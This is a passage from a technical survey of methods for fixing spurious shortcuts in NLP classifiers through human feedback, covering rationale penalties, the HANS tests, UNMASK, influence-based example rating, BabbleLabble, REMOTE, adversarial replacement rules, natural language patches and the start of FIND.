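Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested attention penalties more widely, with four models and 14 versions of tasks from six datasets. Average F1 over three runs improved in 27 of the 56 combinations and got worse or stayed the same in the other 29. They also resampled the runs to estimate how consistent each improvement was. Their percentages work out to ten consistent improvements, five of them with BERT, though three runs are too few for precise estimates.

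The clearest success came when BERT had to recognise arguments in sentences about topics missing from its training data, such as the minimum wage. The penalty raised its F1 by 14% on these topics and by 1% on familiar ones. But on new topics it didn't improve ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, or two models that process text only from left to right, as GPT models do. A penalty that helps one model may therefore not help another on the same task.

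Kamp and colleagues also did not find a good way to predict where rationales help. Carton and colleagues had seen the largest gain where the human rationale alone was most useful to a trained model, but Kamp and colleagues found no significant relation between a similar measure and the gain from the penalty. They did find more support for the point about omissions. In the hate speech posts of HateXplain, models mostly learned better from all the words that at least one annotator had marked than from only those that every annotator had marked.

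The largest of the four models has 160 million parameters, far fewer than the language models now used for much text classification. Kamp and colleagues cite two studies, from 2023 and 2024, in which adding attributions to the prompt improved larger models such as Mistral-7B. Those attributions came from attribution methods, so the studies don't show that such models learn from human corrections.

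### Whether the content of the feedback matters

A penalty on attributions guides the model toward the words that matter, but it also restricts training in a way that may prevent overfitting whatever the words are. Either effect could explain the finding that the penalty mainly prevents bad runs. Either could also explain why the attention penalty that Attanasio and colleagues used against misogyny bias succeeded without human feedback.

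The main comparisons in *ER-TEST*, *XMD* and the two later studies are between training with a penalty based on human rationales and training with no penalty, so they can't separate the two effects. The "random" condition in *ER-TEST* picked sentences at random but kept their human rationales. Carton and colleagues replaced marked words with random ones in the input of a model that was already trained, and accuracy fell. This shows that the marked words contain useful information, but not that a penalty passes that information on to the model.

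Research on models that write explanations has better controls. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) describes training models on shuffled explanations, so that each text is paired with an explanation of a different one. It also compares types of explanation cut to the same length, and concludes that content affects learning and that length doesn't explain the differences. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025), written explanations sometimes lowered performance, and replacing them with blank sequences of equal length removed the harm, which suggests that the content of feedback can make a model worse as well as better.

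For attribution penalties, the following comparisons would help, each with the same tuning effort and all scored on new text:

- Mark the same number of words in each text, but choose them at random. Any gain that remains doesn't depend on which words people chose.
- Choose the random words from the same parts of speech as the human ones. This tests whether the penalty has taught the model anything beyond a preference for, say, adjectives over articles.
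- For feedback that applies to the whole task, penalise a random list of words that are as frequent as the ones people objected to.
- Use a penalty with no human input, such as a stronger general penalty on large weights.

In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, human rationales raised F1 on Movies from 91.0 to 93.1. If random words had raised it to 92.8, people's choice of words would account for only 0.3 of the 2.1 points. Detecting a difference that small would take many more runs than researchers have used so far. With the spread that Ferreira and colleagues observed, the standard error of the 2.1-point gain is about 1.3 points after 15 runs of each model and would be about 2.9 points after three.

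## Shortcuts that marking words cannot express

Some faults would remain even if people always marked the right words, because no individual word causes them. The best-known examples come from the sentence-pair task, natural language inference. The first sentence is the premise, the second is the hypothesis, and the premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis follows from it.

Suppose a model predicts entailment from the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. It wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor", because all five words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. An explanation that masks one hypothesis word at a time gives every word the same score, since each mask lowers the share to four out of five. The reader finds nothing to strike out, because "doctor", "paid" and "actor" all matter to the answer. If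 the developer deletes "doctor" from both sentences anyway, all four remaining hypothesis words still occur in the premise, and the model still predicts entailment.

Changing the weights of individual words can't solve this either. The same premise does entail "The actor paid the doctor", which contains the same words. A model that adds up one weight per word gives both hypotheses the same score whatever the weights are, so it must get one wrong.

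Counterexamples like those in CAIPI can even strengthen the shortcut. If someone marks "doctor" in the pair that is a true entailment, and the program replaces it with "lawyer" in both sentences, the copy is another entailment with complete overlap. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts* (2020) describes the underlying limitation, which is that a developer can see from highlighted words which inputs were important to the model, but not why.

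### The HANS tests

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) showed in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that real models make this mistake. They began with MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for training such models. Among training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, they counted 2,158 that support a rule of always predicting entailment and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right for 89% of these pairs. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise has a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those with a second shortcut, predicting contradiction whenever a negation disappears, so even the exceptions give it little reason to learn about word order.

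McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates. In a third of the pairs, the hypothesis simply shares words with the premise. In another third, it is an unbroken run of words from the premise, as in "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". In the rest, it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, as in "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept". The premise entails the hypothesis in half the pairs of each type.

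Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, did well on ordinary test pairs and almost always recognised the entailments in HANS. On the pairs without entailment, most scores were below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT did better than the others on pairs testing word overlap, but it misclassified every pair in which the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

BERT had done well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues attribute the failure largely to the training data. Adding pairs like those in HANS to the training set reduced the errors. Whole examples can therefore teach a model something about word order that marked words can't.

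### Five kinds of shortcut

People cannot describe a shortcut based on shared vocabulary by marking words, because shared vocabulary is a relation between words. They also cannot use marked words to describe shortcuts that involve properties of the whole text, absent words, grammatical templates tied to a subject area, or concepts spread over many words.

Length is a property of the whole text. In MNLI, hypotheses more than 1.5 times as long as their premise are often neutral, meaning that they neither follow from the premise nor contradict it. When Ravuru and Srivastava used a language model to remove this difference in length, the classifier's probability for "neutral" fell by 11 percentage points on average. If a premise has six words and its hypothesis has 12, deleting any one word from the hypothesis leaves 11, which is still more than 1.5 times six. If a classifier used exactly this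 threshold, a method that scores words by deleting them one at a time would give every word in the hypothesis a score of zero.

Format can be a similar problem. Ravuru and Srivastava also searched for patterns in RewardBench 2, a collection of prompts with preferred and rejected answers, which developers use to test models that rate answers. In one of its six parts, nine of the ten strongest patterns involved features such as length and formatting rather than particular words. They didn't test whether any model relies on these patterns.

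Shortcuts that depend on a missing word are hard to mark because an explanation can highlight only words that are present. In another MNLI pattern, "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" occurs in only one of the two sentences. Of the pairs with this pattern, 73% are contradictions, and editing the pattern out lowered the classifier's probability of contradiction by about 9 points. A reader could mark "never" in the premise, but the word belongs there, and the classifier is reacting to its absence from the hypothesis.

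A grammatical template is a fixed sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that correctly answers "Where is Paris located?" with "France". The model also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same template.

To study how models learn this, they fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on about 21,600 facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a person's occupation or a place's country, had its own template. When they put facts into a template from a different subject area, the largest model's accuracy fell from 94% to 40%. Within the usual subject area, it scored 93% whether they replaced key words with synonyms or antonyms, so the template could outweigh the meaning. But it scored only 13% on nonsense sentences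 that kept the template, so the Paris example is more extreme than typical.

The evidence is weaker for models that Shaib and colleagues did not train themselves. They tested instructions for judging the sentiment of tweets, with some words replaced by synonyms. OLMo 2 scored 85% accuracy on familiar templates and 48% on unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 69% and 36%. But they counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, so the unfamiliar cases were ones the model had already failed. It was likely to do badly on those again with synonyms, whatever the cause. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o had been trained on these templates, and they tested no reasoning models.

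A concept spread over many words is closer to what people can mark. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, Ravuru and Srivastava tested a pattern covering the names of ethnic, religious and racial groups. Editing out the names lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 52 points. This is an upper limit on the pattern's effect, because the edits could also remove other patterns. Marking "Muslim" in one comment would correct only that name, and covering them all would take a complete word list.

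The same problem occurs in clinical notes. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) used Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to decide whether patients used drugs. Removing mentions of alcohol and smoking from the notes changed the model's answer in 31.7% of cases. Their main experiment left hospital discharge summaries unchanged and varied only the patient's gender in the prompt, which changed between 9.7% and 53.5% of diagnoses, depending on the disease. Because a person could easily mark the word for gender, this experiment doesn't test a shortcut spread through a long note.

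### Finding patterns without a person

A length ratio or a missing word can't be highlighted, but it is easy to write as a line of code. Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline, UNMASK, published in August 2026, uses this to search for shortcuts automatically. On MNLI it worked as follows:

1. A language model read 5,000 training pairs without their labels and proposed 625 patterns. Each came with a line of code that returns true or false for any pair.
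2. The pipeline removed duplicates, and language models checked the code against its description and repaired it. This left 172 distinct tests.
3. The pipeline ran these tests on the training pairs and kept patterns that were associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. It discarded patterns that were almost universal within a label or predicted the label poorly, then selected the ten with the highest combined score for coverage, precision and strength of association.
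4. For each pattern, it looked at pairs that had the pattern but a different correct label. If the classifier still chose the associated label unusually often, the pattern went on to the final test.
5. GPT-4o edited pairs to remove the pattern. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked that the relation between the sentences had not changed. A pattern counted as a shortcut if the edits significantly lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label.

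The nine patterns confirmed for BERT and the six for RoBERTa include all three versions of word overlap. Three patterns linked to contradiction influenced BERT but not RoBERTa. An example is "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise combined with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis.

The code can also help with the repair, because it shows which training pairs contain a shortcut. In the method that worked best on HANS, a small model receives only information about which patterns are present, and its predictions are combined with the main model's during training. This reduces the training signal for the main model to learn the patterns itself. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose by 12.58 points, from 52.4% to 65.0%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. The results varied considerably across the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. RoBERTa already scored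 74.5% without correction and gained 4.1 points.

On film reviews, UNMASK confirmed no shortcuts. In two collections, it had enough examples to test 13 patterns, all of them groups of sentiment words such as "stupid" or "excellent". Editing the words out while preserving the sentiment hardly changed the classifier's probabilities. The final test can therefore reject strong correlations, but the classifier may still have used shortcuts, since the pipeline can only test patterns that the language model proposes.

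UNMASK finds patterns without human involvement. This helps with rare patterns, because a program can check every text, while a reader might see ten. But nobody judges whether a pattern is a fault. On CivilComments, the confirmed "shortcut" with the largest effect was derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic. A developer could read ten such patterns in a few minutes and take the legitimate ones off the list of shortcuts.

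The pipeline also can't find some faults. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that topic, style and features hidden inside the model can't be written as true-or-false tests on the text.

Sakib and colleagues correct predictions without identifying a shortcut. Their method measures which answer the model favours at each layer. If the preference grows clearly stronger between an early layer and the last one, the method pushes the final answer in that direction. If an early preference for "yes" fails to grow, the method pushes the final answer away from "yes". If the early and late layers favour different answers, it leaves the final answer alone. On the discharge summaries, this fixed 17.7% of errors and made 1.3% of correct answers wrong.

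The share of diagnoses that changed with the patient's gender fell only from 25.1% to 21.5%. The share that changed with mentions of alcohol and smoking fell more, from 31.7% to 16.8%. The method needs no human feedback, but it doesn't give the developer a description of the fault to check.

### Judging whole training examples

People can also give feedback on whole training examples instead of words. An influence function estimates which examples are worth showing them. If $z$ is a training example and $z'$ is the case that needs explaining, the influence is

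$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z),$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to its parameters and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that giving $z$ more weight in training should reduce the loss on $z'$. An exact calculation is very slow for large networks. *FastIF* (2020) introduced a faster approximation and reported that extra training on influential examples, without human judgement, improved accuracy on HANS by 2.5%.

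*HILDIF* (Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) added a person to this process. It started from five MNLI pairs and used FastIF to find the training pairs that should help most with each one. An expert rated each training pair from 1 to 5 for similarity to the starting pair, meaning that both contained the same kind of shortcut. The program then made ten reworded copies of the training pair for each rating point (30 copies for a pair rated 3) and trained BERT further on them.

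The table shows accuracy on the HANS pairs without entailment, using 20 influential examples per starting pair. In the versions without ratings, every example counted as a 5.

| Training | Shared words | Unbroken run of words | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before correction | 1.0% | 1.3% | 5.7% |
| Random starting pairs, no ratings | 2.4% | 3.9% | 17.0% |
| Random starting pairs, expert ratings | 2.1% | 4.2% | 19.2% |
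| Handpicked starting pairs, no ratings | 3.8% | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| Handpicked starting pairs, expert ratings | 20.8% | 18.8% | 41.6% |

The ratings made a large difference only when the researchers had picked starting pairs that contained the shared-word or unbroken-run shortcut, so they had to know what they were looking for. Zylberajch and colleagues suggest that randomly chosen pairs were hard to compare because many contained several shortcuts or none.

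Even the best results remained below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on true entailments also fell, from 99.6% to 92.7% for shared words, so overall accuracy on those pairs rose only from 50.3% to 56.7%. One expert gave all the ratings, and there was no control with random ratings. Since lower ratings also produce fewer copies, some of the gain might come from the amount of extra training rather than the expert's judgement.

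Correcting labels wouldn't remove the overlap shortcut. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes CINCER, which finds the training examples that lead a model to flag a new label as suspect and lets a person relabel the new example, the old ones or both. This helps when labels are wrong, but the 2,158 MNLI pairs that encourage the overlap shortcut can all have correct labels. The problem is that the dataset has too few exceptions to the shortcut.

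Comparing examples can also help people find a pattern. *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* (2023) presents a dashboard for comparing a sentence pair with others in the dataset and trying variations suggested by GPT-3. The paper groups the faults found this way into semantic relevance, logical fallacies and bias.

When a developer already knows the shortcut, influence can become part of the training objective. Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, compare two groups of training examples with the same label as a chosen example. Group $A$ has the same version of the shortcut as the chosen example, and group $B$ has a different one. If the shortcut doesn't affect the model, both groups should have about the same influence, so training also reduces

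$$\mathcal{J} = \bigl(\bar{I}_A - \bar{I}_B\bigr)^2,$$

where $\bar{I}_A$ and $\bar{I}_B$ are the average influences of the two groups. To make this practical, Han and Tsvetkov measure influence by how closely two examples' gradients point in the same direction.

One of their experiments used a shortcut that people could not identify by marking words. BERT had to decide whether the main verb of an artificial sentence ended in "-ing", but the order of "the" and "a" also predicted the label in 99.7% of training sentences. Both articles occurred in sentences of either class, so only their order was informative. On test sentences where the order was much less reliable, influence tuning raised accuracy from 75.3% to 88.2%.

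In the other experiment on influence tuning, the shortcut was a word at the start of each text. Influence tuning raised accuracy from 76.0% to 80.5%, but removing the word gave 85.0%. The method is therefore more useful when the shortcut is not a word that can be removed.

No person gave feedback in either experiment, and both used artificial shortcuts. Someone also has to name the shortcut and label which training examples contain it. When Han and Tsvetkov limited those labels to 5% of the examples in the "-ing" experiment, accuracy was 81.7%, excluding training runs that failed completely. Code like UNMASK's could label examples automatically when the shortcut is a length ratio or shared vocabulary. When it is a topic or writing style, a developer would need another way to identify it, such as a person's full-sentence description or a feature inside the model.

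## Turning rules and sentences into training signal

A written explanation can state conditions that highlighted words can't. For example, someone judging whether a news sentence describes two people as married can explain a negative answer by saying that "married", "spouse", "husband" and "wife" are all missing, which leaves nothing to highlight. In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, Hancock et al. (2018) collected such explanations for BabbleLabble, which turns them into training data.

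### From one sentence to many labels

BabbleLabble works in five steps:

1. A person labels a text and writes a sentence giving the reason.
2. A parser translates the sentence into a rule, a small program that returns either a label or nothing for any text.
3. The system runs the rule on a large collection of unlabelled texts.
4. Where several rules label the same text, a statistical model combines their labels into one probability.
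5. An ordinary classifier trains on the result.

The newsgroup word "host" shows what a sentence can add. Suppose a reader labels "The priest raised the host" as Christianity, "because 'priest' occurs within five words before 'host'". The rule returns "Christianity" when that condition holds and nothing otherwise. On four unlabelled posts, it gives these results:

| Unlabelled post | Rule's label | Correct label |
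|---|---|---|
| "The priest blessed the host and the wine." | Christianity | Christianity |
| "Posting host: campus server. Is there any evidence for miracles?" | none | atheism |
| "Our minister held up the wafer." | none | Christianity |
| "The priest was a rude host, and I saw no evidence for God." | Christianity | atheism |

The rule correctly ignores "host" in the header. Deleting the word would do the same, but would also remove it from the communion post. However, the rule misses the minister and fires wrongly on the last post.

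Other rules can soften the misfire. In BabbleLabble's model, the probability that post $x$ belongs to Christianity works out as

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-\sum_j w_j \lambda_j(x)\bigr)}, \qquad w_j = \ln\frac{a_j}{1-a_j},$$

where $\lambda_j(x)$ is 1 if rule $j$ returns Christianity, −1 if it returns atheism and 0 if it returns nothing, and $a_j$ is the estimated share of the rule's labels that are right. Suppose the "priest" rule is right 80% of the time, and a second rule, which labels posts with "no evidence" as atheism, is right 90% of the time. Their weights are 1.39 and 2.20, so the last post gets a 31% probability of Christianity. Without the second rule, it would get 80%.

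The system isn't given the accuracy of each rule, so it estimates this from how often the rules agree, and gives less weight to a rule that often conflicts with the others. This works badly when rules share a mistake. If several people write rules based on different header words, those rules will mostly agree, and the system will treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

### Thirty explanations against plain labels

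BabbleLabble's parser uses 200 hand-written templates for phrases such as "is within five words of". It skips words it doesn't recognise and returns every reading it can find as a candidate rule. Filters then discard any rule that mislabels the text the person was explaining, gives every text the same label or largely duplicates another rule. For the marriage task, 30 explanations produced 156 candidate rules, of which only 10% were correct translations. After filtering, 19 rules remained, of which 84% were correct.

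Hancock and colleagues tried three tasks: deciding whether two people in a news sentence are married, whether a chemical causes a disease, and whether a kinase (a type of enzyme) acts on a protein. Writing 30 explanations took about as long as giving 60 labels. The table shows the final classifier's F1 in percent.

| Training input | Marriage | Disease | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 explanations | 50.1 | 42.3 | 47.3 |
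| 60 labels | 15.9 | 32.6 | 42.1 |
| 300 labels | 17.2 | 37.5 | 51.0 |
| 1,000 labels | 22.8 | 41.9 | 57.6 |
| 3,000 labels | 41.8 | 44.5 | not tested |
| 10,000 labels | 55.0 | not tested | not tested |

Explanations had the largest advantage in the marriage task, where only 8% of the sentences are positive, so 60 random labels would include about five positives. In the protein task, fewer than 300 labels were enough to match the explanations.

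The comparison leaves out the separate labelled set of 773 to 2,796 examples that both approaches used to choose training settings. Someone wrote the disease explanations by translating existing program code into English, so they don't show what an annotator would write about new examples.

Once the filters were in place, better parsing hardly helped. Average F1 was 46.6 with the simple parser and 46.8 with perfect translations prepared by hand. The rules were often a bigger problem than the parsing. One person explained that a couple was married because "husband" came right before the first person's name. The correct translation of this explanation was 13.6% accurate. A mistranslation that looked for "husband" before the second person's name was 66.2% accurate, probably because in phrases like "Joan and her husband Gordon" the word comes between the two spouses.

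### Letting rules match loosely

People who explain one text tend to include details that few other texts share. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2019) found in *Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree* that strict rules had 83% precision but 14% recall on TACRED, a dataset for identifying relations between people, organisations and other entities. On restaurant reviews, recall was 4%.

Their neural execution tree breaks a rule into parts and scores how well a text satisfies each, from 0 to 1. A small network scores how similar a word is to the one in the rule, so "minister" can partly match "priest". A text that slightly exceeds a distance limit gets partial credit, but left and right remain strict. The scores of two conditions combine as

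$$p \wedge q = \max(p+q-1,\,0), \qquad p \vee q = \min(p+q,\,1).$$

If a rule requires "priest" and "host", and a post has "minister" (a match of 0.8) and "wafer" (0.7), the post scores 0.5, so the classifier gives it less weight in training than a closer match. Small mismatches add up quickly under this formula, and a text that matches each of five conditions at 0.8 scores zero.

Wang and colleagues collected explanations from crowd workers for two relation tasks and two sets of customer reviews. For the reviews, the classifier judges the reviewer's opinion of one aspect, such as the price. The lower rows give F1 in percent.

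| | TACRED | SemEval | Restaurants | Laptops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 170 | 203 | 45 | 40 |
| Strict rules applied directly | 23.3 | 33.9 | 7.7 | 13.1 |
| Classifier trained on strict rules, as in BabbleLabble | 30.8 | 43.9 | 71.2 | 61.5 |
| Classifier trained on plain labels, same annotation time | 30.4 | 54.1 | 71.4 | 52.0 |
| Classifier trained with loose matching | 45.6 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 62.8 |

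Training on strict rules clearly beat training on plain labels only on the laptop reviews, and it did much worse on SemEval. Loose matching beat plain labels on all four datasets, but its benefit is smaller with a pretrained model. On the restaurant reviews, loose matching beat training only on exactly matched texts by 4.7 points with an LSTM and by 1.5 points with BERT.

In both systems, people explain their own labels before there is a trained model to inspect. Their rules add knowledge about the task, which might happen to weaken a shortcut, but people don't write them in response to a fault they have seen.

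### REMOTE: sentences about a model's explanations

*Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces REMOTE, a system that does ask people to respond to a trained model. REMOTE adapts a classifier to text from a new source when the original training data is no longer available.

An annotator sees an unlabelled text from the new source with each word shaded by its attribution. The annotator labels the text and, if the shading looks wrong, describes the pattern and says which attributions should rise or fall. For example, a sentiment classifier classified "They prove more distressing than attractive" as positive and gave "distressing" a low attribution. The annotator described the pattern as a negative word followed by "than" and a positive word, and said the negative word's attribution should rise.

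REMOTE parses the description into a rule and searches for other texts that match it, exactly or loosely. In this case it found "Self-flagellation is more depressing than entertaining", so the same advice also applies to "depressing". The parser recognised 301 expressions, and annotators reworded their explanations until the parser could read them.

The advice can also concern the interaction between two words or phrases, which Yao and colleagues define as

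$$\varphi(p,q) = \phi(p) - \phi_{-q}(p),$$

where $\phi(p)$ is the attribution of $p$ and $\phi_{-q}(p)$ is its attribution when $q$ is masked. If the name of a group has an attribution of 0.6 next to an insult and 0.1 when the insult is masked, the interaction is 0.5. An annotator can therefore comment on the combination separately from the name.

REMOTE retrains the model with explanation regularization, using a target of one where the annotator asked for an increase and zero where they asked for a decrease. It applies the same kind of penalty to interactions. The fuller version of REMOTE also copies the annotator's label to every text that matches the rule exactly.

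Yao and colleagues took hate speech classifiers trained on HatEval, a collection from a 2019 research competition, and on Stormfront posts, and adapted them to posts from Gab. They also adapted a sentiment classifier from Amazon music reviews to the film reviews in SST. Three computer science graduate students wrote the explanations. The first table shows how much effort this took and how widely the resulting rules applied.

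| | HatEval to Gab | Stormfront to Gab | Amazon to SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation time | 80 minutes | 94 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Texts inspected | 212 | 285 | 47 |
| Explanations written | 34 | 40 | 29 |
| Texts matched exactly | 329 | 237 | 1,308 |
| Correct labels among them | 75% | 72% | 94% |

For hate speech, the students spent about 12 seconds on a label, 5 on the shading and 25 on each explanation they wrote. For sentiment, the times were 4, 2 and 14 seconds. They found something to correct in 62% of the film reviews but only 14–16% of the Gab posts.

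The next table gives F1 scores, in percent, for a large version of BERT on text from the new source. Distillation, the best of the methods using plain labels, penalises the new model for departing from the old model's predictions.

| Training | HatEval to Gab | Stormfront to Gab | Amazon to SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 31.4 | 41.9 | 87.7 |
| Plain labels, same annotation time | 40.7 | 45.0 | 88.5 |
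| Plain labels with distillation | 43.3 | 48.8 | 89.4 |
| REMOTE, attribution and interaction advice only | 37.5 | 45.7 | 89.4 |
| REMOTE, advice and copied labels | 46.1 | 52.2 | 90.3 |
| All available labels for the new source | 52.5 | 53.8 | 94.4 |

The full version of REMOTE did best for the time spent on all three transfers, although its lead over distillation was not statistically significant for HatEval. For Stormfront, it lowered F1 on the original kind of text from 59.5 to 49.0, about as much as plain labels did.

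Most of the gain seems to come from the copied labels. In a separate experiment with the smaller BERT, the labels alone raised F1 on Gab from 29.5 to 45.1 for the HatEval classifier, and adding advice raised it to 46.6. For the Stormfront classifier, F1 rose from 42.1 to 49.0 with labels and to 51.1 with both. The comparison with plain labels also favours REMOTE because the plain-label classifiers had fewer than 500 posts to learn from. For REMOTE, the students explained only hateful posts, and the researchers added 1,400 or 1,600 random Gab posts that they assumed to be harmless.

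The advice had a clearer effect on bias. On template sentences about different groups, advice without copied labels reduced the false-positive gap in all four combinations of starting data and model. With the large BERT, the gap fell from 124.3 to 55.5 for HatEval and from 17.1 to 0.5 for Stormfront. With RoBERTa, adding the copied labels raised the gap above its uncorrected level, from 61.6 to 97.8 for HatEval and from 43.8 to 77.5 for Stormfront. A developer who looked only at F1 would choose the version with labels and miss the larger gap.

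Adding advice about interactions to advice about attributions raised F1 by one to three points, which is within the variation between runs. Yao and colleagues also had no group that wrote explanations without seeing the shading. The experiment therefore shows that such sentences are useful training data, but not how much the model's explanations helped people write them.

### Accepting or rejecting replacement rules

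Judging a rule is easier than writing one. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a program that proposes rules for changing a text's wording without changing its meaning. If the classifier's prediction changes anyway, it depends on something irrelevant.

The program paraphrases each text by translating it into French and Portuguese and back, and keeps paraphrases that change a correct prediction. It generalises these into replacement rules, such as "movie" to "film", and drops rules that often alter the meaning. For example, it drops the rule that replaces "What" with "Which", because "What is he doing?" would become "Which is he doing?". From the remaining rules, it picks a small set that causes many different mistakes. A person reviews this set and accepts the rules that reveal a bug.

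Changing "is" to "was" turned 4% of a film review classifier's correct predictions into wrong ones. For example, its prediction for "It is a really good show to watch" changed from positive to negative. Experts judged that an average of 17.3 out of 20 proposed rules for this classifier preserved meaning, but only 8.7 out of 20 for a system that answers questions about pictures, so the human check removed many bad proposals.

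To repair the review classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues took the 16 rules that at least 20 participants had accepted and applied them to the training reviews. They retrained the classifier on both the originals and the altered copies, then applied the same rules to reviews it had judged correctly. The share of these altered reviews that it got wrong fell from 12.6% to 3.4%. Errors on unaltered reviews went from 22.1% to 21.3%, a difference no larger than retraining alone can cause.

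This is similar to CAIPI's counterexamples, except that one accepted rule generates copies across the whole training set. But the test used the same rules as the repair, so it doesn't show that the classifier became less sensitive to other changes of wording. The method also can't reveal a shortcut that survives paraphrasing. If every paraphrase of a post keeps its header, none will expose the classifier's reliance on the header word "posting".

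### Patches that override a model

A developer who knows what is wrong may not want to retrain the model at all. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, let developers write corrections in the form "If (condition), then (consequence)", such as "If review gives 1 or 2 stars, then label is negative". One part of the system, the gate, estimates the probability $g$ that the condition holds for a text. Another, the interpreter, makes a new prediction $I$ from the text and the consequence. The final prediction mixes $I$ with the model's original prediction $f$:

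$$\mathrm{Fix}(x) = g\,I + (1-g)\,f.$$

Suppose the model gives a one-star review a 0.7 probability of being positive. If the gate is 0.9, the patch lowers this to $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.07$. A keyword rule for "1 star" would also match the Yelp review "Will deduct 1 star for the service but otherwise everything was excellent". With a gate of 0.1 and an original prediction of 0.95, that review stays positive at about 0.86.

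Murty and colleagues trained the gate and the interpreter once, on artificial examples built from templates. The examples included invented words whose meaning changed from one example to the next, so the model could get them right only by using the patch. Developers could then add or remove patches without retraining.

They tested patches on T5, a language model from 2019. The first three columns show accuracy on reviews that mention stars, reviews with slang such as "bomb", and sentences that use those slang words literally. The last column shows F1 on a marriage task whose data comes from a different source than the training data.

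| | Stars | Slang | Literal uses | Marriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patches | 93.1 | 89.1 | 100.0 | 65.5 |
| Keyword rules | 92.7 | 91.9 | 88.1 | 61.0 |
| Patch text added to the input | 90.8 | 85.2 | 70.1 | 65.7 |
| Gated patches | 94.5 | 93.2 | 100.0 | 72.9 |

It took more than 100 labelled examples to match the patches for stars and marriage. It took only 16 for slang, but training on those made the model worse at literal uses of the same words, as if it had learned that "bomb" always means "good".

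The patches for the marriage task worked less reliably than the score suggests. Murty and colleagues wrote seven, and six of them lowered F1 when used alone because the gate opened for sentences to which they didn't apply. With all seven available, the system used the patch with the highest gate value, which was often a better choice. Even so, in about 28% of the cases where a patch corrected a wrong prediction, the patch's condition was false.

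The developers wrote these patches after reading 10 to 20 mistakes for each problem, without seeing why the model had made them, so the patches respond to errors rather than explanations. Patches are also poorly suited to correcting shortcuts, because an override has to name a label and "posting" should count for neither class. A patch that labelled every post containing "posting" as Christianity would replace one shortcut with another. REMOTE's users can ask for a lower attribution without saying what the label should be.

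### What language models change

Most of these systems depended on people writing explanations that a program could parse. *Teach me how to Label* (2021) describes parsing as critical to the earlier work and uses a text-to-text language model to write the labelling rules instead. It argues that a more accurate parser would let people write looser and more informative explanations.

The language models in UNMASK already turn descriptions of patterns into code. They wrote those descriptions themselves, so this didn't test whether they can interpret people's comments, but the translation step is the same. Using a language model for that step removes the need for 200 templates or a list of 301 expressions. BabbleLabble's parser couldn't handle an explanation that mentioned "the subject of the sentence".

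A language model can also judge directly, without code, whether a text meets a condition, such as a customer complaining about the atmosphere of a restaurant. Murty and colleagues reported in 2022 that T5 and GPT-3 misused patches placed in their input, often by copying the patch's label. Current models follow instructions far better, so those results are a poor guide to their abilities. Direct judgement would largely solve the problem of "minister" not matching "priest", but it would also put the language model's faults into the training labels. If the model treats "Muslim" as a sign of abuse, a classifier trained on its labels can learn the same shortcut.

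A correctly parsed explanation can still produce a bad rule. Even a perfect parser would have turned the "husband" explanation into a rule that was wrong most of the time. Someone still has to run the rule on labelled texts to find that out.

A comment can also be too vague for any interpreter to translate confidently. If a user writes that "host" has nothing to do with religion, the user may mean the word in headers or the word everywhere. These readings lead to different corrections, and only the first would let the word count in a post where a priest raises the host. A language model could find or write such a post and prompt the user to say whether the word should count there, much as Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to accept or reject a rule after seeing what it did.

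## Disabling hidden features after people inspect them

A neural network first turns a text into a list of numbers, called learned features, each of which responds to certain patterns in the text. Its final layer then adds up these features, with a weight for each, to choose a class. If people could tell what each feature responds to, they could disable the ones that respond to irrelevant patterns. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020), short for "Feature Investigation and Disabling", turned this idea into a debugging method.

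### From a word cloud to a mask

The experiments tested the method on convolutional networks, which were then a popular choice for classifying text. Such a network slides small filters along the text. A filter two words wide computes a value for every pair of neighbouring words, and the network keeps only the highest value as one learned feature. The networks had 30 features, ten each for runs of two, three and four words (n-grams).

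FIND works in six steps:

1. Split the trained network in two. The extractor turns a text into its learned features, and the final layer turns those features into a probability for each class.
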